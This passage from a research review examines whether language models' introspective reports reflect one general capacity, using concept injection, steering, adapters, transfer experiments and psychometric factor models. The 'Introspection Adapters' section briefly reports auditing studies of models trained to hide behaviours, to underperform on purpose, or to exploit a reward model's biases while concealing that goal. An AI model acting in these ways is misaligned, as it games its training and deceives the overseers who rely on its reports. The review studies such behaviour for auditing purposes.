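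Models' willingness to report a state can also create false clusters. Developers may let a model state its confidence but not claim a mood. Confidence tests would then cluster separately from tests of affective states, even if models could introspect on both kinds of state equally well. Burnell and colleagues found that training can similarly separate ordinary abilities, with instruction-tuned models doing better on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) but worse on language modelling (−0.50).

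Forcing an answer is only a partial solution. The prompt in the self-assessment study included a warning that departing from the required format would be penalised, so models had to give a number for self-esteem whether or not they had any self-esteem. Forced choices between two sentences or two answers are safer because they don't require a model to claim an inner state.

Games that need no self-report still depend on a model's willingness to give up a question. Some of Ackerman's models hardly ever passed a question to a teammate, even one who was always right. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found something similar when they had models rate questions in advance and then let them decline some. They scored how well each model chose which questions to decline, on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved from 0.32 to 0.59 when it first considered the effort required. Gemini 3.0 Flash never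 scored above 0.07, although its advance ratings contained useful information about its mistakes. Cacioli's Gemini models also kept almost all their answers, so reluctance to decline looks like a trait of the Gemini family that would lower its scores on any test that rewards declining.

Researchers could measure willingness separately, for example by recording how often a model directly answers harmless questions about itself, and then control for it alongside capability. This could again remove real differences in introspective accuracy, since a developer might train a model to deny inner states because its reports about them were unreliable. Changing one model's willingness and testing it again would be more informative. Suppressing refusals improves the detection of injected concepts, which suggests that some low scores come from reluctance.

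## Testing for a shared mechanism by intervention

An intervention compares a model with an altered copy of itself. The two share nearly all their knowledge and verbal skill, so these can hardly explain a difference in accuracy. Statistical controls, by contrast, are applied to comparisons between models that differ in many ways at once. If disabling one component makes a model's reports about both its confidence and injected concepts worse, but not its answers to ordinary questions, then both kinds of report must depend on that component. A correlation between models couldn't show this.

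A component may have nothing to do with introspection even if disabling it makes several kinds of introspective report less accurate. For example, disabling whatever lets a model write numbers would ruin every numerical report it makes. An intervention also shows only how one model works. With these limits in mind, researchers have tried to locate the mechanisms behind introspective reports, to steer or disable them, and to train models on one kind of report to see whether others improve.

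### Where the mechanisms are

In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Lindsey found that noticing an injected concept and recognising a forced reply were most sensitive to intervention at different layers. A third ability, naming an injected concept while copying an unrelated sentence, was most sensitive at the same layer as the first, about two-thirds of the way through the network. He suggests that the first and third abilities share mechanisms.

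The evidence that the two abilities share a mechanism is weak. Both tasks require the model to name an injected concept, so the abilities could peak at the same layer because a concept vector injected there most easily affects the model's words. Lindsey also tried only a sample of layers, so abilities that peak a few layers apart could appear to peak together. And the best layer for an injection need not be the layer where the model detects it. Rubin and colleagues found that OLMo 3 32B picked out the disturbed sentence 89.6% of the time when they injected at the first layer, but only 37.7% when they injected six layers later.

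*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* goes further by disabling parts of the circuit. The researchers injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, and studied detection and naming separately. To test naming alone, they started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought and let the model fill in the concept. Detection worked best when concepts were injected in the middle layers, while naming kept improving as the injection moved towards the last layers.

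The researchers then intervened on the "gates", late features that promote "no" by default. An injection normally suppresses these gates. When the researchers reset the most influential ones to their values without an injection, detection fell by about three-quarters, from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming fell by only about a fifth, from 57.7% to 46.2%. The two abilities therefore depend on largely different parts of the network, although the drop in naming suggests some overlap. This fits the behavioural finding that models often detect an injection but name the wrong concept.

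Within detection, however, much of the mechanism is shared across concepts. Hundreds of thousands of features suppress the gates, and many respond to particular subjects. Geological features, for example, respond to an injection of "granite", and astronomical ones to "constellations". But these features converge on a common set of gates, so the model does not need a separate detector for each concept.

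This mechanism is general for one kind of state, and it might serve others too. If the same gates control whether a model reports being unsure of an answer, they could help produce a general factor. But many of the gates are also active in ordinary text just before or during a negative answer to a question. They may partly be a mechanism for answering "no" to any question, in which case sharing them would be a form of method variance.

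Two results count against the simplest version of this explanation, in which an injection just pushes the model towards "yes". First, removing the 200 features that most strongly promote "yes" made no meaningful difference to detection. Second, the researchers subtracted one concept's vector from another's and injected the result in both directions. If detection depended on a single direction that promotes "yes", the model should detect at most one of the two injections. Among pairs of easily detected concepts, it detected both 23.3% of the time. The obvious next experiment is to set the gates back while asking the model about its confidence, and while asking simple factual questions whose correct answer is "yes".

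### Whether and where

Zou and colleagues found a similar separation of functions in three smaller models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or not at all, and asked the model to choose the position or answer "none". In each model, a group of 32 attention heads in the middle layers affected whether it reported a position at all, while one or two heads in a later layer helped determine which position it chose.

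One experiment combined activations from different runs to separate the two roles. When the first group of heads came from a run with an injection at one position and the later heads came from a run with an injection at another, the model usually reported the position from the later heads' run. When the first group came from a run without an injection, the model reported a position less often, even when the later heads had information about where the injection was.

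Zou and colleagues chose these heads using digits as labels for the positions, then reused them with letters or words as labels, in order or shuffled. The heads still had their effects on average, so the mechanism is not specific to one set of labels. But accuracy varied widely. Llama 3.1 8B located 71.6% of injections with ordered digits and 27.2% with shuffled words. A shared mechanism can evidently produce very unequal scores when the questions differ, so low correlations between formats would not prove that the formats use separate mechanisms.

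It is unclear whether the two studies found the same circuit. In Gemma 3 27B, disabling all attention in any one layer barely affected detection, and the important components were in the feed-forward blocks. Zou and colleagues changed heads in several layers together, so the results are compatible if the heads can compensate for one another. Models could also use different circuits to answer "yes" or "no" and to choose a position.

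### Removing the reluctance to answer

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports one of its largest gains from suppressing refusals. The researchers removed a direction in activation space that refusals depend on, without training the model to introspect. At half the usual injection strength, Gemma 3 27B's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%. The share of trials on which it both detected and correctly named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

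A lower threshold for saying "yes" could explain most or all of the rise in detection. The later hit and false-alarm rates give a $d'$ of about 1.8. The original model had an observed false-alarm rate of 0%, but its true rate is uncertain. If the true rate was about 0.12%, or one control trial in 850, $d'$ was already 1.8 and only the threshold moved. A higher true rate would mean that sensitivity improved as well.

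Removing refusals did not change the gates' usual pattern of activity, so refusals probably hold detection back through a partly separate mechanism. If removing them also improved reports about moods and preferences, the common cause might be a willingness to answer rather than shared access to internal states.

A trained vector had an even larger effect. The researchers trained the vector, which they added at one layer, on examples with 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others. Detection rose by 74.7 percentage points and naming by 21.9, with no false alarms. They think the vector mainly makes the model more assertive in reporting what it already detects, partly because it helped even with concepts injected at layers after the vector's.

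### Steering one state to improve reports of another

If a model has a single introspective capacity, an intervention that strengthens it should improve reports about several states together. *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) reports more selective improvements. The study compared small models' ratings of their wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity with probe scores from the preceding reply. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probe scores explained 12% to 54% of the variance in the ratings. Steering the model along one concept's direction sometimes made its ratings of a *different* concept more accurate, raising the explained share of variance by up to 30 percentage points.

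In the March 2026 version, steering one concept improved ratings of another only for particular pairs. The revised version keeps this result and still describes the improvement as selective and specific to the concept. Interactions between particular states explain that pattern more easily than a general monitor becoming more accurate. But with four concepts, there are 12 ways to steer one and rate another, each tested at several strengths, so the largest gain is bound to be partly due to chance.

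A larger share of explained variance may not mean better introspection. Suppose wellbeing accounts for 30% of the variance in wellbeing ratings, and the rest is noise. If steering along another concept nearly doubled the standard deviation of the model's wellbeing, the figure would rise to about 60%, even though the model would turn its state into a rating exactly as before. Comparing the standard deviation of probe scores with and without steering would test for this.

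The ratings may also not have been very accurate. In the same researchers' eight-model study, probe readings taken before the question explained very little of the variance in ratings. A more decisive experiment would steer each state in turn and record all four ratings each time. If reports are specific, steering wellbeing should move the wellbeing rating far more than the others.

### Whether deciding and reporting use the same parts

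The experiments so far mostly impose a state on the model. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* instead looks for a connection between a decision the model has learned to make and its report of how it decides. The researchers repeated Plunkett and colleagues' invented-character experiment on open models. They trained the models only on the characters' choices, using an adapter (a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model).

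Qwen3-32B learned to choose correctly long before it could describe its choices accurately. After 1,000 training steps, the weights implied by its decisions correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but the weights it reported correlated at only 0.25 with the implied ones. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The training contained no reports, so practice in the report format cannot explain why the reports became more accurate.

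To find out what had changed, the researchers removed the adapter's layers in sequence. The preferences in the later version depended on layers five or six places earlier. Qwen3-14B had failed to give accurate reports, but its reports became markedly more accurate when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. They suggest that a network's existing machinery for putting things into words can use a preference only if the preference sits early enough in the network.

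If this suggestion is right, a model could have one general mechanism for reporting its states and still describe some well and others badly, depending on where each state is located. Its scores would then look like those of a model with many narrow channels.

The researchers also measured how far deciding and reporting rely on the same weights. They trained 64 small adapters in 32 matched pairs, one on top of each version of Qwen3-32B. For each, they estimated how much every part contributed to the decisions, giving a list of numbers $a$, and how much it contributed to the reports, giving a second list $b$. The similarity between the lists is

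$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

which is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions and 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for models with accurate reports and 0.08 for models with inaccurate ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.16 to 0.36.

These similarity scores are estimates, so the researchers also switched parts of the adapters on and off. They ranked an adapter's weight matrices by their importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and ran the other task. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the adapter's full effect. This is the best evidence in this group of studies that a model can use the same computation for a report as for the behaviour it describes.

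The similarity score isn't yet reliable enough to judge an individual model. If scores are normally distributed in each group, a randomly chosen accurate reporter would score higher than a randomly chosen inaccurate one about 82% of the time. All the accurate reporters in this comparison used the version of Qwen trained for 3,000 steps, and all the inaccurate ones used the version trained for 1,000, so the longer training could have changed the similarity for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The researchers also suggest that an accurate model with low similarity may be a "correct confabulator", which describes its preferences correctly through an unrelated process.

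The method was used on only one kind of report, but it would also suit comparisons between kinds. Researchers could calculate which parts of a model contribute to its confidence reports and which contribute to its reports of injected concepts, then measure how similar the two lists are. They would also need to make the same comparison with an unrelated question that has the same answer format, because any two tasks that end in a number will share some parts.

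### Training that spreads to new content

In 2023, Perez and Long proposed training models on introspective questions with checkable answers, hoping the accuracy would carry over to reports nobody can check. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) discusses their proposal while arguing that a model's sense of its own states should be distinguished from introspection. If introspective accuracy is one trainable capacity, it should carry over as they hoped. The results so far are fairly encouraging when only the content of the questions changes.

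In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) asked GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B each question several times and used the agreement between the answers to work out how confident the model should be. They then trained the models to state that confidence on academic questions, school mathematics and trivia. After training, the probability that GPT-4.1-mini gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one rose by 0.17 on new questions from the same areas, and by 0.05 on questions about medicine, law and common misconceptions. The number of right answers hardly changed, so the improvement was in how well the models judged their answers.

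Training a model to report some learned behaviours can also help it report others. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known habit, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context. They trained one adapter to make these versions describe their habits, then attached it to models that other researchers had trained in different ways to have other behaviours. One test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that they were trained not to disclose. An automated investigator with the adapter and ten guesses per model found the behaviour in 59% of cases, compared with 53% for the next best tool.

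The adapter was less successful with behaviours that were already in the model before the adapter was trained. Models described two such behaviours in 8% and 10% of replies, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviours were added later. Without the adapter, both figures were 0%. The adapter also produced false confessions. Models trained to underperform on purpose admitted to something like this in 33.0% of replies, but models with other faults did so in 15.8%.

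In one test, the adapter helped a model report its habits but not the goal behind them. The model, a version of Llama, had learned to exploit the biases of a reward model, the system that scores replies during training, and to hide that it was doing so. It admitted to 16 of its 52 biased habits with the adapter and 2 without it. But even with the adapter, it never said that it was trying to get high scores from the reward model, which was the goal of all 52 habits.

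### Training that stops at new questions

The gains are much less reliable when the question changes, even if it concerns the same state. Steyvers and colleagues also trained models to choose which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. The table gives simple averages for GPT-4.1-mini over the three unfamiliar subject areas. The first column shows how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and the second shows how often the model chose the question it answered more consistently when asked repeatedly. Chance is 0.5 in both columns.

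| Training | Rating one answer | Comparing two questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Rating only | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Comparing only | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Training on either task alone did not improve performance on the other. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned two distinct routines instead of two ways to express one sense of uncertainty. Training on both together brought the largest gains, which they take as a sign of partly shared representations. The advantage of joint training did not fully hold for Llama 3.1 70B, which did slightly worse on comparisons after joint training than after training on comparisons alone (0.66 against 0.69).

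Their conclusion is slightly stronger than the data support. A model might use the same uncertainty signal in both tasks but learn to convert it into a number in one and to choose between two questions by comparing their signals in the other. Training on one task would then not help with the other, even though both use the same signal. The tasks also differ in timing, because the model gave its rating alongside an answer but compared the two questions before answering either.

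Binder and colleagues found something similar when they trained models to predict their own behavior. They then tested the models on the Situational Awareness Dataset, which measures what models know about themselves and their circumstances. The models improved on a task that closely resembles the training, in which they predict their own tokens, but not consistently on the others. They also failed to predict features of their longer replies, such as the sentiment of a film review or the name of a story's main character.

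Binder and colleagues suspect that a model silently works out its reply and then reads off the property it was asked about. This would explain why models have trouble with long replies, which they can't work out in one step. The same skill would be of little use for noticing an injected concept. Some of the other failures are less informative because they came from tests, such as hiding messages in text and deliberately underperforming, that demand control over output more than knowledge of internal states.

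Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) make a more optimistic claim in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*. They trained Llama models to say which of ten sentences had received an injection, then tested them on a task they had not been trained on, which was to say which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. For the 1-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from 9.6% to as much as 60.6% on the trained task and from 30.2% to as much as 52.2% on the new one. The researchers interpret the improvement on the new task as a sign of a general mechanism for reading such disturbances.

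Guessing would have given 50%, however, so the trained model was barely better than chance on average. It started well below chance, which in a balanced test means that it tended to choose the weaker injection or that strong injections disrupted its answers. Larger models gained less. The 3-billion-parameter model went from 41.6% to 42.5% at best, and the 8-billion-parameter model from 44.1% to 48.1%.

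One sign of real transfer does not show in the averages. At the best layer and strength, the smallest model's accuracy on the new task rose from 49.9% to 100%. But the tasks are similar enough that a model that has learned to pick the most disturbed sentence out of ten can use the same rule on two sentences with unequal injections.

### Gains from training on something else

Introspective reports can also improve without any introspective training. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the version of Gemma 3 27B without post-training claimed to detect an injection about as often on control trials as on real ones. In a related OLMo model, accurate detection first appeared after preference optimisation, in which a model learns to favour the better of two replies. Training on 5,000 randomly chosen pairs of replies produced a hit rate 14.4 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. Any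 one subject area in the data was enough to produce some accurate detection, and none was necessary, so the training probably didn't work by teaching facts about introspection.

Locating a disturbance seems to develop differently. After OLMo 3 32B had been pretrained on 8.4 billion tokens, Rubin and colleagues' probe could identify the disturbed sentence 98.3% of the time, but the model's own answers were still at chance. By the end of base training, before any preference optimisation, the model usually answered correctly at the same setting. A model can thus become able to answer two questions about a disturbance at different stages of training, although the studies used different injections and slightly different models.

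### Controlling for the answer format

When training a model on one self-report task improves its performance on another, it may have learned only how to handle that kind of question. In the study by Hahami and colleagues, both tasks describe injected thoughts, list numbered sentences and end with the word "SENTENCE", which the model follows with a digit. Training could teach the model to treat such questions as answerable and to stop favouring certain digits. A rise from below chance to roughly chance is about what one would expect if it learned only this.

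One of their comparisons gives a rough idea of how much this matters. They trained another copy of the smallest model on the same kind of prompts and answers, but with random noise in place of concept vectors. This copy reached only 14.9% on the trained task, yet its accuracy on the new task still rose by 7.4 points, about a third of the 22-point gain in the best condition. The control is imperfect because the model also learned a little about locating disturbances from the noise.

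A cleaner control would train a second copy on the same prompts and the same digits, with an equal number of examples, but ask about something visible in the text, such as which sentence mentions an animal. Both copies would then take the second introspective test. The part of the gain that format cannot explain is

transfer = gain after introspective training − gain after format training

If the second test rose by 15 points after introspective training and by 11 after training on animals, only the 4-point difference would be evidence of a shared capacity. Shuffling the correct answers is a simpler control, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used something like it. With shuffled preference pairs, the difference between hits and false alarms shrank from 14.4 points to 0.6. Unlike training on animals, though, shuffled answers teach a model that evidence is useless for this kind of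 question, which could make the control copy look worse than it should.

Binder and colleagues' method provides another control. They trained a second model on the first model's behaviour, using identically worded questions that addressed it as "you". If the second model improved as much as the first on other tests about itself, the cause would have to be the format or general knowledge, because its training contained nothing true about its own states.

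Failed transfer needs a control as well. A model trained to compare two questions may rate its confidence badly only because it has never practised using the scale. Researchers could first have it practise rating something unrelated, such as the length of a text, until it uses the whole range of numbers. If its confidence ratings then improved more than those of a copy with the same practice but no training in comparison, the two tasks would have something in common.

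## Which patterns of results would point to one capacity or many

Test scores can correlate across models because of question formats or general capability, and an intervention shows only how one model works. A study that combined correlations with interventions could rule out much more than either alone. It would have to distinguish five explanations. In three, the tests measure introspective accuracy, which is one general capacity, a few clusters of abilities, or many narrow channels. In the other two, models rank similarly across tests only because the tests share a format, or because some models are better at almost everything.

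| Account | Correlations between different states | After changing the format and controlling for capability | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capacity | Positive for every pair of states | Still positive for every pair | Disabling one component worsens reports about all the states but not ordinary answers; training on one state helps with the others |
| A few clusters | High within a family of states, low between families | The same families remain | Damage and training gains spread within a family only |
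| Many narrow channels | Near zero, although tests of the same state correlate | Near zero | Damage and training gains stay with one state |
| Format artefact | High only when the tests share a format | Near zero | Training on visible facts in the same format helps just as much |
| Capability artefact | Positive, and the tests also correlate with ordinary benchmarks | Near zero | Disabling whatever the tests share also worsens ordinary answers |

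Three of the accounts predict correlations near zero once the controls are in place, so researchers also need the uncontrolled correlations to tell those three apart.

Existing data show patterns that resemble both artefacts. In the eight models that Martorell and Bianchi studied, average ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus all rose over ten turns of conversation while the matching probe scores fell, so changes in the underlying states do not explain why the ratings rose together. Kearns found that a standard factor model of ordinary benchmark scores produced a dominant factor that seemed to stand in for model size.

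### The correlation that matters most

Several of these influences can operate at once. Suppose that every test score is

score = 0.5 × introspection + 0.4 × format skill + 0.4 × capability + everything else

where the influences are uncorrelated and each format needs its own skill. Two tests of different states in the same format share all three influences, so they correlate at 0.5² + 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.57. In different formats they share only introspection and capability, which gives 0.41. Controlling for capability subtracts 0.16 from each correlation and divides the result by 0.84, the share of each score's variance that remains. The next table compares these correlations with what researchers would find if there were no introspection factor.

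| Correlation between tests of different states | With an introspection factor | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Same format | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Different formats | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Same format, capability controlled | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Different formats, capability controlled | 0.30 | 0 |

A study that used one format and ignored capability would find a correlation of 0.32 even if the models had no introspective ability in common. That is slightly higher than the 0.30 that a careful study would find if the models did have such an ability in common. The deciding figure is therefore the controlled correlation in the bottom row, which is the correlation between different states, across formats, with capability controlled.

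An imperfect capability score adds little bias. Even with a reliability of 0.7, it would leave a controlled correlation of only 0.05 when the true value was zero. Correlated format skills are a bigger problem. For example, a model that is willing to rate its states may also be willing to describe them. If the format skills correlated with one another at 0.5, the controlled correlation would be 0.10 even without an introspection factor.

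Separate clusters of states and a weak general capacity could produce the same average correlation. Suppose the battery covers four states in two clusters, and each test has a loading of 0.5 on its own cluster's factor instead of a general one. The controlled correlation would be 0.30 for two of the six pairs of states and zero for the other four, which averages 0.10. A general capacity with a loading of 0.29 on every test would give the same average. Researchers therefore need to look at each pair of states, not just the average.

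Researchers also need to check that tests of the *same* state correlate across formats. If each state has its own channel with a loading of 0.5, those correlations should be about 0.30 after controlling for capability. If the correlations are near zero, the tests are not measuring anything stable, so a lack of correlation between states is not evidence of narrow channels.

### Many causes can look like one

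Even a controlled correlation of 0.30 for every pair of states would not prove that one mechanism produces all the reports. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson first made this objection to Spearman's general factor in 1916, using experiments with dice. In his sampling theory, the mind contains many small, independent elements, which he called bonds. Each test draws on a random sample of these bonds, and two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

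Suppose a language model has a thousand small circuits that contribute only to self-reports, and that models differ independently in how well each circuit works. If every test draws on a random 300 of them, two tests will share about 90. The correlation is the shared part of the variance, 90 / 300 = 0.30. In general, if tests $j$ and $k$ draw on shares $p_j$ and $p_k$ of the circuits, the expected correlation is

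$$r_{jk} = \frac{p_j\,p_k\,N}{\sqrt{p_j N}\,\sqrt{p_k N}} = \sqrt{p_j}\,\sqrt{p_k}$$

where $N$ is the number of circuits. This is a product of two numbers, one for each test, just as in Spearman's one-factor model. *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) concludes that the two theories are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply radically different views of how the brain works.

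Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that sampling theory is not a real alternative because any bond can in principle help with any test, which makes each bond a small piece of general ability. The share of bonds that a test uses is then just its loading on the general factor. He also argues that the theory does not explain how the mind would divide a task among bonds and combine the results. Tredoux is right that the correlations give no reason to prefer bonds. But the difference matters more for language models than he thinks it does for people, because researchers can disable parts of a model. If four tests each drew on a random 300 of the thousand circuits, only about 8 circuits would contribute to all four tests, while about 410 would contribute to just one. A general monitor, by contrast, should contain components whose loss damages all four kinds of report.

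*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) summarises three objections by Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck to sampling theory as an account of human intelligence. First, some very narrow tests have high loadings on the general factor. Second, some tests that seem unrelated correlate strongly, while two that seem closely related, repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards, correlate only modestly. Third, brain damage sometimes causes very specific impairments, whereas sampling theory predicts general ones. The third objection depends on how widely the elements of each test are scattered through the brain, since an injury to a few of them could still affect some tests much more than others.

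Researchers may be able to distinguish the theories without interventions. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a set of research notes, points out that a few factors restrict which combinations of expected scores are possible, while a large number of sampled abilities need not. If one factor fully determined the expected scores on ten tests, a model's expected score on one test would determine its expected scores on the other nine. Language models can answer thousands of questions, so researchers could estimate expected scores quite precisely. However, the one-factor model used for introspection also gives each test a stable component of its own, which would loosen the restriction as sampling many abilities can.

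### Abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas and colleagues propose another explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps the others develop. They compare the mind to a lake, where clean water, plants and fish support one another. Lakes with clean water may therefore also have more plants and fish, even without a single underlying quality that produces all three.

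In their model, ability $i$ has a level $x_i$, which grows at a rate

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i\sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\,\frac{x_j x_i}{K_i}$$

The first term is growth towards a limit, $K_i$, at a speed set by $a_i$. The second is the help from other abilities, where $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ helps ability $i$. Growth stops when

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j$$

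Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities. The limits were uncorrelated and every $M_{ij}$ was 0.05. The final abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted them well. When every $M_{ij}$ was zero, the correlations were close to zero.

Solving the last equation with these settings shows why. Each ability is proportional to its own limit plus a fifth of the sum of all 16 limits. That sum raises or lowers all of a person's abilities together, as a general factor would. Yet one person may have a high sum because of excellent memory and another because of excellent language skills. With only four abilities, each ability's effect on the others would have to be stronger, but an $M_{ij}$ of about 0.11 would be enough to produce a correlation of 0.30.

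Mutualism can also produce clusters. When van der Maas and colleagues put abilities in groups of four and set the strength of their positive effects on each other to 0.08 within groups and 0.02 between groups, they obtained four correlated factors.

Introspective abilities might also strengthen each other while a language model trains. Learning to represent uncertainty might make it easier to predict upcoming outputs, and the reverse. Nobody has shown this, but if mutualism is right, correlations between these abilities should start near zero and rise during training. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested whether the general factor strengthens with age in 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. It found only a weak rise up to about age 10, and much or all of that seemed to come from differences in the number of subtests. The study did not confirm mutualism, although it had important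 limitations. To test the prediction in language models, researchers would need checkpoints from many families at comparable stages of training, and would correlate the scores separately at each stage.

Disabling one introspective ability in a trained model is a quicker way to test whether the abilities share a mechanism or only helped one another develop. If they only helped one another develop, disabling one should leave the others intact. Training one ability is less informative, because the others could improve in either case.

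### One mechanism can look like many

The opposite mistake is also possible. A model might use one mechanism for several kinds of report even though its scores seem unrelated.

Measurement error can lower the correlation, and so can small differences between models. Suppose a study includes only the most capable models, and their introspective ability varies half as much as it does in a broader sample. If everything else varies as before, the controlled correlation falls from 0.30 to 0.10. This may not be a serious problem for confidence, because Liu and colleagues cite evidence that metacognitive efficiency varies substantially between models with similar task performance. It is harder to say whether it is a serious problem for the other states.

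Separate bottlenecks in reporting could hide a shared mechanism even if the scores were free of error. If one mechanism gave each model the same $d'$ on every test, with an average of 1.0 across models and a standard deviation of 0.5, the tests would correlate perfectly. But if each kind of report failed completely in a random half of the models, leaving a $d'$ of zero, and these failures were independent, the correlation would drop to 0.17.

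Real bottlenecks can be strong enough to change how models rank. Zou and colleagues asked three models to locate an injected concept, using different labels for the possible positions:

| Model | Digits in order | Number words in shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2% | 39.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 57.5% |

Qwen was the worst of the three models with one set of labels and the best with the other, even though the state was the same and, on average, the same attention heads still affected the answers. Across the three models, scores with the two sets of labels correlate at −0.73, which is meaningless as an estimate but shows how misleading a small sample could be.

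Prompts can have the same effect. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that the document about introspection that helped Qwen2.5-Coder-32B detect injections reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, where chance is 50%. A battery that used the document for every model, or for none, would give misleading results for at least one of these two.

A report can depend on a state and still score badly on accuracy. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* trained Qwen3 models to make choices for invented characters. The versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters chose well, but they described their preferences worse than chance, with the described weights correlating negatively with the weights the models used. If that pattern is reliable, the reports contain information about the preferences, but an accuracy score would rank these models below one that guessed.

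Interventions can also miss a general capacity. Mazancieux and colleagues point out in their review that several brain regions could each perform the same kind of computation. A language model might learn similar monitoring circuits in several places, one for each state. Disabling one circuit would then affect only one kind of report, even if the method of monitoring was general and some models had learned it better than others.

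### A study that could separate the accounts

A feasible study could use 16 tests, one for each combination of four states (confidence, injected concepts, upcoming outputs and decision weights) and four answer formats. It would also include tests that are not about the model's own states, to measure how well the model handles the answer formats, including any skill common to all four.

The sample would need to consist of open models, because researchers must be able to alter their activations and train them. Forty models from 25 families might be realistic. If models within a family are as alike as in the earlier example, the forty would provide about as much information as 31 independent models. Detecting a single correlation of 0.30 takes about 85 independent models, but the study could average over the 72 pairs of tests that share neither state nor format, which would cancel many of the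 chance errors.

By a rough calculation from the worked case, the average controlled correlation would usually fall within 0.09 of zero if every state had its own channel. If the true correlation were 0.30 for every pair, the average would usually fall between about 0.18 and 0.42. The study could therefore distinguish a moderate general factor from none, but it could not reliably distinguish a true correlation of 0.10 from zero or 0.20. For a single pair of states, the margin around zero would be about 0.17, so the study would detect only fairly clear clusters.

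Researchers should run each test on every model at least twice, with new questions and several hundred trials each time. They should vary the wording between runs and include prompts with and without an explanation of how introspection might work. They should also vary the sampling temperature. Liu and colleagues report that raising it has opposite effects on metacognition in the Mistral and Gemma 2 families, so a single setting for all models could favour one family.

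The decision-weight tests are the most likely to fail. All the Qwen3 models in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* learned to choose well, but only the 32-billion-parameter model began to recover accurate reports. These tests would add little if most of the sample scored near the minimum. A pilot should check for this before the main study, and if so, tests of another internal state could replace them.

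Before collecting the main data, the researchers should publish the factor models they will compare and the results that would count against each account. Preregistration is useful only if the accounts predict different results. Cacioli, for example, preregistered the hypothesis that no single model would rank first on all six of his tasks. The data supported it, but with 20 models this would usually happen even if the six scores were strongly correlated.

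Predicting results that the factor model has not seen is a harder test. Kearns compared his models partly by how well they predicted benchmarks left out of the fitting. Here, researchers could predict each test using only the nine tests that share neither its state nor its format. In the worked case, the average of those nine would correlate at 0.46 with the left-out test after controlling for capability. If the channels were narrow, or if only format and capability affected the scores, the correlation would be zero.

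### One transfer experiment

A training experiment could then take six of the models, from different families, and train one copy of each to report injected concepts in all four formats. Training in several formats matters because Steyvers and colleagues found that training on one confidence task did not reliably improve performance on another. The injections should also vary in layer. When Hahami and colleagues trained their smallest model with injections at one layer, it located 28.2% of injections on average, compared with 60.6% when the layer varied.

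A second copy would get the same amount of practice on questions about the visible text, to control for format. Both copies would then take the tests of confidence, upcoming outputs and decision weights. The researchers should also check ordinary benchmarks, because training can lower a model's general performance. One version of Hahami and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model fell from 69.6% to 61.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

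### How to read the results

If the controlled correlation is about 0.30 and similar for all six pairs of states, and the left-out tests are predictable, the results would count strongly against narrow channels and both artefacts, and somewhat against separate clusters. Sampling and mutualism would remain possible. The case for a shared capacity would be stronger if the copies trained on injections also improved more than the control copies at the other reports, but ruling out mutualism would still require disabling components in finished models.

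If the controlled correlation is clearly positive for some pairs of states and near zero for others, both a strong general capacity and completely separate channels become unlikely. The clusters of correlated states should be the same in every format. If they change with the format, they are artefacts.

A controlled correlation near zero would count against a general capacity that differs much between models. The other correlations would then show what is left:

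- If tests of the same state still correlate across formats, narrow channels are the best explanation.
- If tests correlate only when they share a format, the result favours a format artefact.
- If they correlate across formats until the researchers control for capability, it favours a capability artefact. It would not rule out an introspective ability that depends almost entirely on capability.

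If training on one kind of report also improved the others, even though the scores did not correlate across models, the models might share a mechanism that works about equally well in all of them. A lack of transfer would be weaker evidence against a general capacity that training can improve, since training might fix the bottleneck for one kind of report and leave the bottlenecks for the others in place.

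Some results would leave the question open. A controlled correlation of about 0.10 could come from a weak general capacity, two clusters or related format skills. Researchers would also learn little about any of the accounts if most models scored near chance, if the correlation vanished when one developer's models were left out, or if the tests ranked models differently when repeated with new questions. In these cases, they would need better tests or more model families before they could interpret the factor structure.
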